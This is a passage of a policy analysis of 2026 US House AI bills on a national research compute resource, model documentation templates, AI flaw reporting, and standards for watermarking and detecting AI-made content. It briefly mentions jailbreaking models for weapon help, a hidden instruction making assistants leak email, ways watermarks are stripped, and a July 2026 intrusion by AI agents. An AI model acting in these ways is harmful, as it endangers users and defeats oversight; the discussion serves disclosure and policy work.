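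The NSF could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier, whose size would depend on appropriations, costs and demand. Fees could differ by type of user, and users who needed more than their free or subsidized share could buy more at a price based on cost. The NSF could keep the money and spend it on NAIRR. If the appropriation were small, the NSF could legally shrink the free tier to very little.

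Existing research security law would apply, including rules on disclosing outside funding and on taking part in certain foreign governments' talent recruitment programs. NAIRR's staff would have to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but its users would not, so a foreign doctoral student at an American university could run experiments on it.

The bill also has a badly drafted rule that a qualifying organization "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a term that includes China. Read literally, the rule might exclude New York University and Duke University, which both have joint-venture campuses there, though the sponsors probably didn't intend that.

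The committee adopted one further amendment, from Valerie Foushee. The bill already directed the NSF to write guidelines encouraging the software that runs NAIRR to be open source. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) extends those guidelines to resources that others contribute and adds a second goal, interoperability, which means that resources work together across different systems. The guidelines only encourage interoperability, although the amendment's summary says it "ensures" it.

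Interoperability would help, because the pilot includes several kinds of specialized AI chips, and code written for one may not run on another. But the guidelines would now also encourage donors such as OpenAI to make what they contribute open source. Because the text says "to the extent practicable," those companies could easily decline by saying that it isn't practicable.

The NSF has already set up much of this without a statute. Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center. The new center's duties closely match those of the bill's Operating Entity. The bill would add a legal duty to maintain the resource once the NSF director declares the pilot a success,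 and would explicitly allow other agencies to pay for it.

### A $2.6 billion plan and a bill without a budget

In 2023, a task force created by Congress recommended that lawmakers commit $2.6 billion to NAIRR over six years. The pilot has instead relied on agencies' existing budgets and companies' donations, as an NSF official said at a hearing covered by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). As of June 2025, Congress had not fully authorized or fully funded the resource, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025).

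H.R. 2385 wouldn't change that, because it authorizes no money. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost around the time the committee files its written report. In early September, LegiScan still listed the bill's original text as the latest version.

The task force's plan averages about $430 million a year. The NSF office that runs the pilot awarded $249 million for all its programs in fiscal 2025, according to NSF slides (2026). The new operations center will get an average of $7 million a year for coordination and support, an amount that would buy few GPUs.

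### What one allocation buys

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give a sample request that they rate as excellent. The request is for 50,000 GPU-hours, along with time on another type of chip. One training run of the team's model takes about 500 hours on an A100, so the GPU time would cover about 100 runs. A researcher with four A100s would have to run them nonstop for 17 months to get the same amount of GPU time.

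Suppose a team spent all 50,000 A100-hours on training a single language model instead, and assume that:

- an A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second at its peak, and training achieves 40% of that;
- training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word);
- the team uses 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing;
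- renting an A100 in 2026 costs $1.50 an hour.

The allocation would then provide 50,000 × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 0.4, or about 2.2 × 10²² operations. That is enough to train a model with about 14 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens. The computing time would be worth $75,000, and each 50-cent difference in the hourly price would change that value by $25,000. CSET's estimates imply that OpenAI used more than 900 times as many operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

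Another sample is a request for $16,000 of credits to answer the public's questions with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The service would process 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. At the prices given ($5 and $15 per million), that would cost $1,375 a month. The sample incorrectly lists $1,335, even though reviewers check the arithmetic. If a stronger 2026 model cost $5 and $25, the same traffic would cost $2,125 a month and the credits would run out in the eighth month.

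### Should advanced research happen only inside companies?

Obernolte told the committee that as training demands more computing, "advanced AI research might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reported. He wants universities to keep doing this research, as they do now. Epoch AI's count for 2024 shows that his warning comes too late for building the most capable models. It makes more sense for research that examines models, such as the Louisiana team's work on coding assistants, because outsiders can publish findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

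The obvious objection is that the pilot is small. In 2024 CSET estimated that its hardware equaled about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to shut down that October. The 1,360 newer chips on the January 2026 list replace only part of it, and hundreds of projects share them. NAIRR can't support frontier training at close to its current size, but it can support a lot of work on existing models. For instance, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University is using one of the pilot's systems to let researchers study what happens inside large language models.

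Dependence on companies is harder to defend. The pilot's list of private resources showed cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in both September 2025 and January 2026. NSF says the next phase will have a "lean" structure that relies on continued partnerships with technology companies. Donors also sit on the matching committee. Applicants can hide their proposals from donors only if they request government-funded resources alone, so a researcher who wants free credits to look for flaws in a company's model may have to show that company the plan. The bill directs NSF to seek donations and doesn't bar donors from rejecting unwelcome research. A budget for buying model access at ordinary prices would reduce the problem, but the bill doesn't provide one.

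The NSF would struggle to find that money itself. Allen and Taufer report that its total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but that it made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. Without a larger appropriation, more GPUs for NAIRR could mean fewer grants for the researchers who would use them. The agency is putting roughly $100 million into about ten state and regional AI hubs, but Granted's *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026) notes that the money is for people rather than GPUs.

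### The Senate's version

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a companion bill, S. 4441, on April 29, 2026, with Republican Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists no action since its introduction. Committees in both chambers approved earlier versions in 2024.

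The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) is firmer than the House text. It would give the NSF one year to establish NAIRR, whether or not the director considered the pilot a success, and would create a management office to prepare its budget. It would also bar people who work for or act on behalf of the governments of listed countries, rather than organizations that operate there. This avoids the problem with overseas campuses. Like the House text, it doesn't authorize a specific sum.

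## Two voluntary programmes: documenting models and reporting their flaws

Researchers who use a resource like NAIRR to study someone else's model still depend on the developer for basic facts about it, and they need somewhere to report the problems they find. Two of the bills would have NIST address these needs through programs that companies could ignore without penalty. The READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) covers the documentation that accompanies a model, and the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) covers reports of a model's flaws.

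### What the READ AI Models Act would have NIST write

Developers often describe a new model in a document called a model card or system card. A thorough card lists who made the model, what data it was trained on, how it did on tests and where it tends to fail. A school district could use these cards to choose between two tutoring chatbots, but only if both vendors answered the same questions and ran similar tests.

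Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte in December 2025. In her office's *McBride Introduces Bipartisan “READ AI Models Act” to Bring More Transparency* (2025), she called the planned template a "nutrition label" for AI models. Her office says the bill is for small teams in governments, schools and businesses, because large technology companies already produce documentation. Obernolte instead had in mind the regulators who oversee AI in their own sectors.

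The committee's replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461* (2026), would have NIST start a pilot program that produces a template and technical guidelines for filling it in. The template could ask for:

- the model's name, release date, languages and terms of service;
- the developer's identity and where it is incorporated;
- the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends;
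- evaluation results, including tests for unlawful bias and risks to public safety;
- the "model specification", or where to find it.

The model specification covers the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything), any "constitution" that guided training, and the instructions for people who rated the model's answers. If a company told its raters to mark down answers that criticized its products, a complete specification would include that instruction.

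The committee added both the specification and the evaluation results to the version McBride introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *READ AI Models Act* (2025). But the template only "may include" the listed items, so NIST could leave them out, and a developer could leave them blank.

Users could fill in only the parts that suit their purpose. The guidelines would suggest metrics or benchmarks for each part, which might make evaluation results easier to compare. NIST would have to publish a draft or an outline and take public comments for at least 60 days.

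The timetable is weak. NIST would have 12 months from the start of the pilot both to publish the template and to tell Congress whether the pilot had worked, so it could end up judging a template that almost nobody had used. The bill sets no date for starting the pilot, makes the start depend on appropriations and authorizes no specific sum. McBride's office promises a pilot tool that would help people generate documentation, but neither version of the bill requires one.

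### Webster's ban on foreign countries

The House Science Committee adopted the only other amendment, from Daniel Webster, by voice vote. It bars any "foreign country of concern" from contributing to the pilot or participating in it. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, that means China, North Korea, Russia, Iran and any other country the Secretary of State designates.

The amendment names countries, not companies, although Webster could have used a separate term from the same statute, "foreign entity of concern". A Chinese ministry couldn't help write the template. A private Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could probably submit a comment, and it could complete the template once NIST had published it. That is probably good, since Americans who use a Chinese model need its documentation as much as anyone.

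### What companies leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report. They found three clusters:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
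| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Some of the fall comes from the index team changing the indicators and making several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, one of the best performers, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

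The companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the test questions.

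NIST's list would not do much about these gaps. Its only item on training data is the cutoff date, and it has none on computing power or test overlap, though NIST's director could add them. The template should help a small developer that doesn't know what to document. A large developer that knows but prefers not to say could keep withholding the information unless its customers refused to buy a model without a completed template. The bill doesn't tell federal agencies, which are big customers, to ask for one.

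### How a software vulnerability gets its number

Software security has had a common system for reporting flaws since the late 1990s. Someone who finds a bug normally tells the software's maker in private, or a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The finder and the maker keep the bug secret while the maker prepares a fix. An authorized organization, often the maker itself, assigns the bug a number in a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a public record then names the affected product and versions. NIST's National Vulnerability Database can add details such as a severity score.

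Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the OpenSSL encryption software, is catalogued as CVE-2014-0160. It affected versions 1.0.1 through 1.0.1f, and version 1.0.1g fixed it. An administrator could look up the number, check which version a server was running and install the update.

AI failures rarely fit this pattern. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer once in a dozen tries, so a single test may not reveal whether a version has the flaw. The developer of an online model can change it without changing its name, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. A fix may make the failure rarer without eliminating it.

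Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack which works on one system will often work on another. A conscientious researcher might therefore need to warn a dozen organizations, each with its own form, which they estimate could take a day or more. Many people post the attack on social media instead.

Many AI failures have nothing to do with security in the usual sense. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that AI needed its own disclosure process because people were reporting algorithmic harms largely ad hoc. The vocabulary is still unsettled. AVID, a public database of AI failures, uses a provisional definition of "AI vulnerability" and is concentrating on individual reports for now.

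The CVE system has little spare capacity for this extra work. Participants at a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026) said AI tools that find ordinary software bugs had already increased the work of checking reports, fixing bugs and assigning CVE numbers.

### What the flaw reporting bill would set up

Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced H.R. 9333 with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, and Don Beyer. Her office presents the National Vulnerability Database as the model for the bill. The only amendment at the markup was from Ross, a replacement for the bill's full text.

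That text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone or something to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker or a victim. The definition is broad enough to cover a biased hiring tool as well as a data leak, but the word "implicit" will cause arguments. For example, one user will consider a chatbot's refusal to discuss an election a flaw, though the developer may have intended it as policy.

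NIST would bring together companies, academics, nonprofits and agencies to consider definitions for nine terms, including "hazards" and "catastrophes", and to separate security flaws from safety flaws. The group would also develop severity measures, standard report formats, and norms for when to make a flaw public.

NIST could build the database from scratch or adapt an existing national one, and it could hand the work to a university, a research institution or a group of them. It would have to consider whether the database can exchange information with existing systems. The bill does not require anyone to notify developers when a report affects their models.

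CISA would only be a consultant to the program, which seems like a small role for an agency that already coordinates fixes for software vulnerabilities. After November 17, 2026, all reports to CISA must go through its own new reporting platform, VINCE-NT, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Unless NIST connects the two systems, a researcher who wants CISA to act on an AI flaw would have to report it twice.

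The bill would require less for incidents, meaning events that have already happened, such as the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents. NIST would only have to gather people to consider a voluntary process for tracking them, and to assess whether it would be worth the cost. A report to Congress on the whole effort would be due three years after enactment, but the bill sets no separate deadline for the database.

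H.R. 9333 authorizes no specific sum either. The committee approved a narrower predecessor in 2024, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that carrying out the bill would take three employees and $3 million over five years. That bill would have had NIST identify AI vulnerabilities that didn't fit the existing database and update it accordingly. A national database that also accepts reports of safety flaws would presumably cost more, especially if someone has to check the reports.

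### An invented report, from discovery to database

The bill doesn't design a reporting form, but one already exists. Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, on July 1, 2026, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organizations. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), reviews 12 existing forms and proposals and describes the system's aim as connecting existing reporting networks instead of replacing them. The example below assumes that NIST's database accepts FLARE-AI reports.

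Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for a child's dose of acetaminophen. The child weighs 44 pounds, which is 20 kilograms, so at 15 milligrams per kilogram the answer should be 300 milligrams. The chatbot mistakes the pounds for kilograms and answers 660 milligrams.

1. The pharmacist asks the same question 40 times and gets the wrong dose nine times. A second chatbot that runs on the same model fails 11 times in 40, and a competitor's chatbot fails three times. The pharmacist saves the wording, the dates and the version names.
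2. FLARE-AI's form accepts flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents alike. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows only the relevant ones. Nobody took the wrong dose, so this is a safety flaw and not an incident.
3. The form produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients: the developers, a security coordinator and the databases. The July version could deliver reports directly to only a few organizations, so the pharmacist may have to send some copies by hand.
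4. A reviewer at the national database checks the report against NIST's criteria and rates its severity.
5. The first developer changes its model and reports 40 correct answers in a row. The competitor doesn't reply, and nothing in the bill would make it.
6. After whatever delay NIST's norms recommend, the database publishes an entry with the question, the failure rates, the models and dates, and the first developer's response. The entry marks the competitor's flaw as unresolved.

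Steps 4 and 5 are harder than they look. The competitor's chatbot fails 7.5% of the time, so a reviewer who asked it the question ten times would have a 46% chance of seeing no error (0.925 to the tenth power) and might reject a valid report. The first developer's 40 correct answers aren't conclusive either, because a model that still failed 5% of the time would answer all 40 correctly about 13% of the time.

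A useful entry therefore has to give the number of trials as well as a description. AVID's categories already allow for this by distinguishing a problem seen in a handful of samples from a measurement backed by data.

The existing coordinators can help with some reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to the CERT Coordination Center's system, where experts can contact every affected vendor and issue a CVE number. That would work well for a hidden instruction that makes AI assistants leak email. It probably wouldn't work for the pharmacist, because a wrong dose doesn't compromise anyone's computer or data. A national database would add the most for flaws like that one.

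### No legal protection for the person reporting

The pharmacist, who only asked ordinary questions, runs little legal risk, but a researcher who defeats a model's safeguards to show that it will help with a weapon runs more. The company could close the researcher's account, sue for breach of its terms of service, or claim a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under that law. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether testing a model for racial bias counts as security research.

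H.R. 9333 gives people who report flaws no immunity from lawsuits, no protection from retaliation and no right to anonymity. It also gives companies that report their own flaws little protection, since it lacks the confidentiality clause in the AI Security and Innovation Act. By contrast, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which the Great American AI Act draft would renew, lets companies and agencies exchange threat intelligence without liability, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

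Researchers asked for more than the bill offers in 2025. According to the Knight Institute at Columbia University, their proposals would require AI providers to offer "safe harbors", or promises not to punish good-faith research. The researchers also wanted guidance on testing by outsiders and a central system for disclosing flaws. The bill would provide the central system and some of the guidance, but not the safe harbors.

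Jurisdiction explains part of the omission, because changes to the anti-hacking law would go through the Judiciary Committee. But the Science Committee could have asked NIST to write a template safe harbor policy that companies could choose to adopt. NIST could probably do that anyway under the clause on disclosure norms, and it would cost very little.

### Would the companies with most to hide take part?

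One argument for voluntary reporting is that NIST could start sooner, without writing regulations. Developers also tend to be more open with an agency that can't fine them. Anthropic and Google both advised on FLARE-AI. A good mandate would be hard to write while experts still disagree about what an AI flaw is. If the definition were vague and companies faced penalties, some would report many trivial problems and others would have their lawyers argue that real problems didn't count.

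One objection to voluntary programmes is that the companies with the most to hide will stay out. The transparency index, which is also voluntary, gives some evidence on this. It worked well in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. By 2025, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report had dropped from 74% to 30%. That year, the top three scorers all prepared their own reports, and none of the bottom three did.

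Staying out lowers a company's score by itself, since the researchers can then count only what they find in public, so a low score doesn't prove that a company had more to hide. Anthropic didn't prepare a report either, but it still disclosed enough to score on almost every indicator that OpenAI did, plus others. Still, the drop suggests that companies soon stop cooperating when they gain little from taking part.

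The objection is much stronger against the READ AI Models Act than against the flaw bill. Only the developer can say what went into a model, so nobody else can fill in the template if the developer declines. But an outsider can find and report a flaw in a public chatbot even if the developer objects. The missing legal protection is therefore a bigger weakness in H.R. 9333 than the lack of a duty on companies. Outsiders can't see what goes wrong inside a company before release, though, so a legal duty to report, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, makes more sense for serious failures of that kind.

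Aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, while pilots and mechanics can report close calls to a confidential system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, which encourages them to report. H.R. 9333 would create a voluntary system but offers no similar waiver.

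## The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act: standards for identifying AI-made content

When AI systems work well, people can't tell their output from genuine photographs, recordings and writing. Valerie Foushee's Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) would address this by having NIST support research and voluntary standards for identifying AI-made content. The bill would not require anyone to label AI-made content, although an earlier version would have.

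That earlier version, U.S. Congress' *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), cites a December 2022 study in which participants judged whether images were real or deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes). They were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Image generators have improved greatly since then, so people's accuracy is probably lower in 2026.

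### Records of origin

The bill defines content provenance as "the chronology of the origin and history associated with content." Provenance is usually recorded as metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. The best-known specification comes from C2PA, an industry coalition that Adobe helped found.

When a program creates an image, it can save a record of its own name, the AI model and the time. It then computes a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the image, and signs the hash and the record with a secret key. Other software can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered a face in the picture, the hashes will differ. An editing program that discloses its changes can add its own signed entry.

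Eddan Katz of Encypher, a company that verifies AI content, called such data "cryptographically sealed so it can't be faked" in KALW's *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (2026). The seal makes it hard to change the record secretly, but removing the whole record is much easier. A screenshot makes a new file without one, and some websites discard metadata when they compress an upload. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether an image is AI-made, especially as most genuine photographs don't have one either. A valid record can also mislead, since someone could photograph a fake on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures.

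### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. An image generator might change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector with the right key can find. Cropping, heavy compression or redrawing the image with another AI model weakens the pattern. The developer can make the pattern stronger, but a strong enough pattern becomes visible.

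With text, the generator has to adjust its choice of words. Suppose a secret key marks half of all words as "favored", and the model picks favored words 70% of the time. Ordinary writers, who don't know the key, would use them about half the time. A detector counts the favored words and works out how likely that many would be by chance:

| Passage | Favored words | Chance of at least that many in ordinary writing |
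|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | About 1 in 130 million |
| 200 words, half of them replaced | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 20 words, unedited | 14 | About 1 in 17 |

A watermark is easy to detect in a long, unedited passage, but a platform that treated 120 favored words out of 200 as proof would wrongly flag almost 3,000 of every million human-written passages of that length. The method barely works for a short social media post. It also depends on the developer's cooperation, and someone running an open-weight model at home can leave the watermark out.

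H.R. 8893 also covers digital fingerprinting, in which a company derives an identifier from a piece of content and keeps it in a database. The company can later recognize the content even if its metadata is gone, but only if it has already stored the identifier.

### Detectors

A detector is usually an AI model trained on both human-made and AI-made examples. It looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, so it can work without the cooperation of the generator's maker. That makes it the most useful of these tools against criminals who avoid software that marks its output. But a new generator may leave different traces, and compression can hide them. OpenAI withdrew its text detector in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough.

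Even a fairly good detector can lead to many false accusations. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of the human-written ones. It would flag 90 AI essays and 45 human ones, so a third of the accused students would be innocent. If AI had written only ten of the essays, more than four in five accusations would be false.

### How the labeling mandate disappeared

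Foushee introduced the earlier version, H.R. 8479, on April 23, 2026, with Democrat Don Beyer and Republican James Moylan. It would have required providers of generative AI applications to put a machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce, and to take reasonable steps to stop people removing it. Online platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users would have had to show users the information in the disclosure and leave the disclosure in place.

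The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would have had two years to write the detailed regulations and would then have enforced them. A company could also have complied by following industry guidelines that the FTC had approved.

On May 19 Foushee introduced H.R. 8893, a second *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026). This version omits the mandate, gives the FTC no role, and provides no protection that consumers could enforce. The House referred it to the Science Committee alone. The sponsors almost certainly gave up the mandate to get that referral, since a bill with FTC powers would have had to go to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

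The committee then loosened the bill further. The May version would have required NIST to set up task forces on technical standards within 90 days. Under the replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8893* (2026), NIST "may" set them up. Under the May version, the task forces would also have had to aim, where feasible, for the two properties that matter most when someone is trying to cheat: records that software can verify cryptographically and watermarks that are difficult to remove. The replacement drops both aims.

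### What NIST would have to do

The replacement adds a research duty that the May version lacked. NIST would have to support research and testing to improve measurements and standards for tracing where content came from, detecting AI-made content and limiting its harms. Text, audio and video would be priorities, including live audio and video. The bill sets no deadline for this work.

The focus on live media suits the purpose Lofgren described at the markup, which was to counter the use of generative AI to defraud people. A caller who clones a grandson's voice sends no file with metadata attached and won't choose software that adds a watermark. Labels would do little against such fraud, but better detectors might help.

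Lofgren also told the committee that the bill "will create taskforces", but the amended text does not guarantee that. If NIST did create them, each would have 270 days to recommend standards and identify barriers to using them. A report to Congress would be due within a year of the task force's creation, and every two years after that until the end of 2031. Members would come from AI developers, platforms, news organizations, creators' groups and other fields, and their work would inform standards written by private bodies. They would also have to consider guidance on privacy, because a record of a photo's origin could reveal more about the photographer than they want to share.

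A lack of money could prevent all of this. The bill authorizes no specific sum, and it bars NIST from paying for the task forces with funds from its other programs. The work is also optional, and agencies often decide against optional work when they have no money for it.

Even the research duty is only partly new, because a section of the 2020 Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act already directs NIST to support research on standards for examining synthetic content. The bill would repeal that section, and its own provisions would expire on December 31, 2032. The repealed section probably wouldn't take effect again, so NIST could have no specific duty in this field from 2033.

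### Music and still images

The committee adopted one amendment to the replacement text, also from Foushee. It adds music and visual content, "including digital images", to the kinds of material for which the task forces could support labeling standards. The replacement had listed text, audio and video but not images, an odd omission in a bill about deepfakes.

But the House Science Committee's text of the amendment changes only that list. NIST's research priorities still don't explicitly include still images or music. Music counts as audio, and NIST could, but wouldn't have to, add images under a clause on other media that face "significant barriers". If NIST never set up the task forces, the amendment would have no practical effect.

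### Three withdrawn amendments

Lofgren, April McClain Delaney of Maryland and George Whitesides each offered an amendment and then withdrew it. All three proposals were voluntary for companies.

Lofgren's amendment would have let NIST run a pilot of up to 18 months on how companies tell users that content is AI-made, or that they are talking to an AI system in real time. The House Science Committee's copy shows that it would also have deleted the ban on moving NIST funds. Lofgren had introduced the pilot as a separate bill the day before. Her office's summary, *Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act* (2026), points out that users may ignore a badly designed notice and that a notice suited to a children's chatbot may not suit every product, which is a good reason to test notices before requiring them.

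McClain Delaney's amendment would have had NIST support voluntary standards for checking users' ages without collecting more personal data than necessary. According to the House Science Committee's text, it would also have given the task forces more detailed instructions on privacy, including when a company may keep personal data to investigate fraud.

Whitesides proposed an amendment to create a standard that would let parents set one screen-time limit across a child's phone, tablet, computer, game console and television. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* describes the amendment as covering the sharing of screen-time information, which makes it sound worse for privacy than it was. The amendment text the committee published would have minimized data exchange between devices and ruled out a central database of children's activity.

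The Science Committee may have wanted to avoid interfering with other talks on age checks and parental controls, which could explain the withdrawals. Opposition to mandates can't explain them, because none of the amendments contained one. The Washington Examiner's *House reaches deal on pornography age verification and social media protections* reports that leaders of both parties on Energy and Commerce announced a child-safety agreement the same week. Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* describes the package, which would require age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual content harmful to minors, and strict default parental controls for children under 13.

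That doesn't account for Lofgren's pilot, which had little to do with pornography or screen time. Without the pilot, H.R. 8893 has NIST work on identifying AI-made pictures but gives it no specific task on how a chatbot should tell users that it isn't human.

### Who supports the bill

Creators' groups and technology companies endorsed the April version partly because of its mandate. In *Reps. Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, the Authors Guild said labeling AI-made work would be more effective than its own "Human Authored" certification mark. The Society of Composers & Lyricists wanted federal disclosure rules enforced by the FTC. A group representing photographers and illustrators hoped platforms would license more human work, perhaps to avoid the rules on AI images.

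Adobe praised how the April bill divided responsibility between AI developers and platforms. Adobe has a commercial interest in the bill because its editing software can write provenance records. Bria, which makes generative AI models, said people should know when songs and videos include AI-made material.

Rep. Valerie Foushee's office listed all of these supporters again in June, after the mandate was removed, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds. They may see standards as a first step toward the rules they asked for. Neither list includes any of the largest AI developers or social media companies, which would have had the most to do under the April version.

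### What a federal standard could add to California's law

California has had a binding rule since August 2, 2026. Its AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers of these systems must put durable, hidden markers in images, video and audio, according to Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

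| | April bill (H.R. 8479) | H.R. 8893 as amended | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI companies mark images, video and audio? | Yes | No | Yes, above the user threshold |
| Must platforms act on the marks? | Yes, by showing them to users | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
| AI-written text | Voluntary standards | Research and possible standards | Not covered |
| Enforcement | FTC | None | State attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |

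The European Union's rules took effect on the same day and go further. They cover text and require chatbots to identify themselves, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). Brittney Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output.

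H.R. 8893 has no preemption clause, so it would leave these laws in place, and it could make California's work better. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains that each covered company has to provide a free tool that checks whether its own system made or altered something. Someone with a suspicious video from an unknown source might have to try a dozen tools. If the markers had a common format, one tool could read them all. Ball similarly complains that a provider can comply fully with the European rules while a person who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The task forces could fill this gap by working on how platforms read and display marks.

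California also relies on others to write standards. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. NIST could help such bodies by testing competing methods under the same conditions and publishing how often each mark survives cropping and how often each detector mislabels human work as AI-made. Companies that sell these tools have a reason to choose tests that make their products look good. Research on text would also be useful, because California's rules leave text out and Europe requires text marks that are still easy to defeat.

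If H.R. 8893 became law on March 1, 2027, and NIST set up the task forces that day, their recommendations could arrive as late as November, almost eleven months after California's platform duty begins. Companies will have built their systems by then. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) reproduces a statement from the experts who led Europe's work on marking, who said their rules already align with California's. A separate American format at that point would probably do more harm than good, so NIST would be more useful testing the formats companies already use.

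## Three bills on AI education and the AI workforce

Three bills in the June package would support AI education and training, mostly by letting the NSF fund teaching and research. The LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) is for school pupils and their teachers. The NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) would mainly support college students, though it also covers working teachers and research on how to teach AI. The Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) is for people who build, test or govern AI systems.

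| | LIFT AI Act | NSF AI Education Act | Workforce for AI Trust Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main support | Teaching materials and teacher training | Scholarships, short fellowships, research on teaching | Research fellowships, a guide to AI jobs |
| Who could apply | Colleges and nonprofits | Colleges; for research, also nonprofits and groups that include companies | Universities; for testing work, also nonprofits |
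| Money | No figure in the committee's summary | About $1.06 billion a year, shared with other NSF work on AI | No specific sum |
| Check on results | Grants could pay for ways to measure AI literacy | A report after seven years | No report on the fellowships |

### AI lessons in schools

The LIFT AI Act defines AI literacy as the age-appropriate ability to use AI effectively, "critically interpret outputs", solve problems and reduce risks, according to the text on congress.wiki. These are different skills. A pupil can learn in an afternoon how to get a fluent history essay from a chatbot, but needs some knowledge of history to notice that the essay contains an invented quotation.

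The NSF would award competitive grants to colleges and nonprofits, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The money could go toward curricula, teacher training and tools for evaluating AI literacy. AGORA's summary doesn't list school districts as applicants, so a district would probably need to partner with a college or nonprofit.

Mike Kennedy of Utah cast the only vote against the bill and didn't explain why. Some conservatives oppose any federal role in what schools teach, though the role here would be mild, because the bill would offer grants without requiring any school to teach AI.

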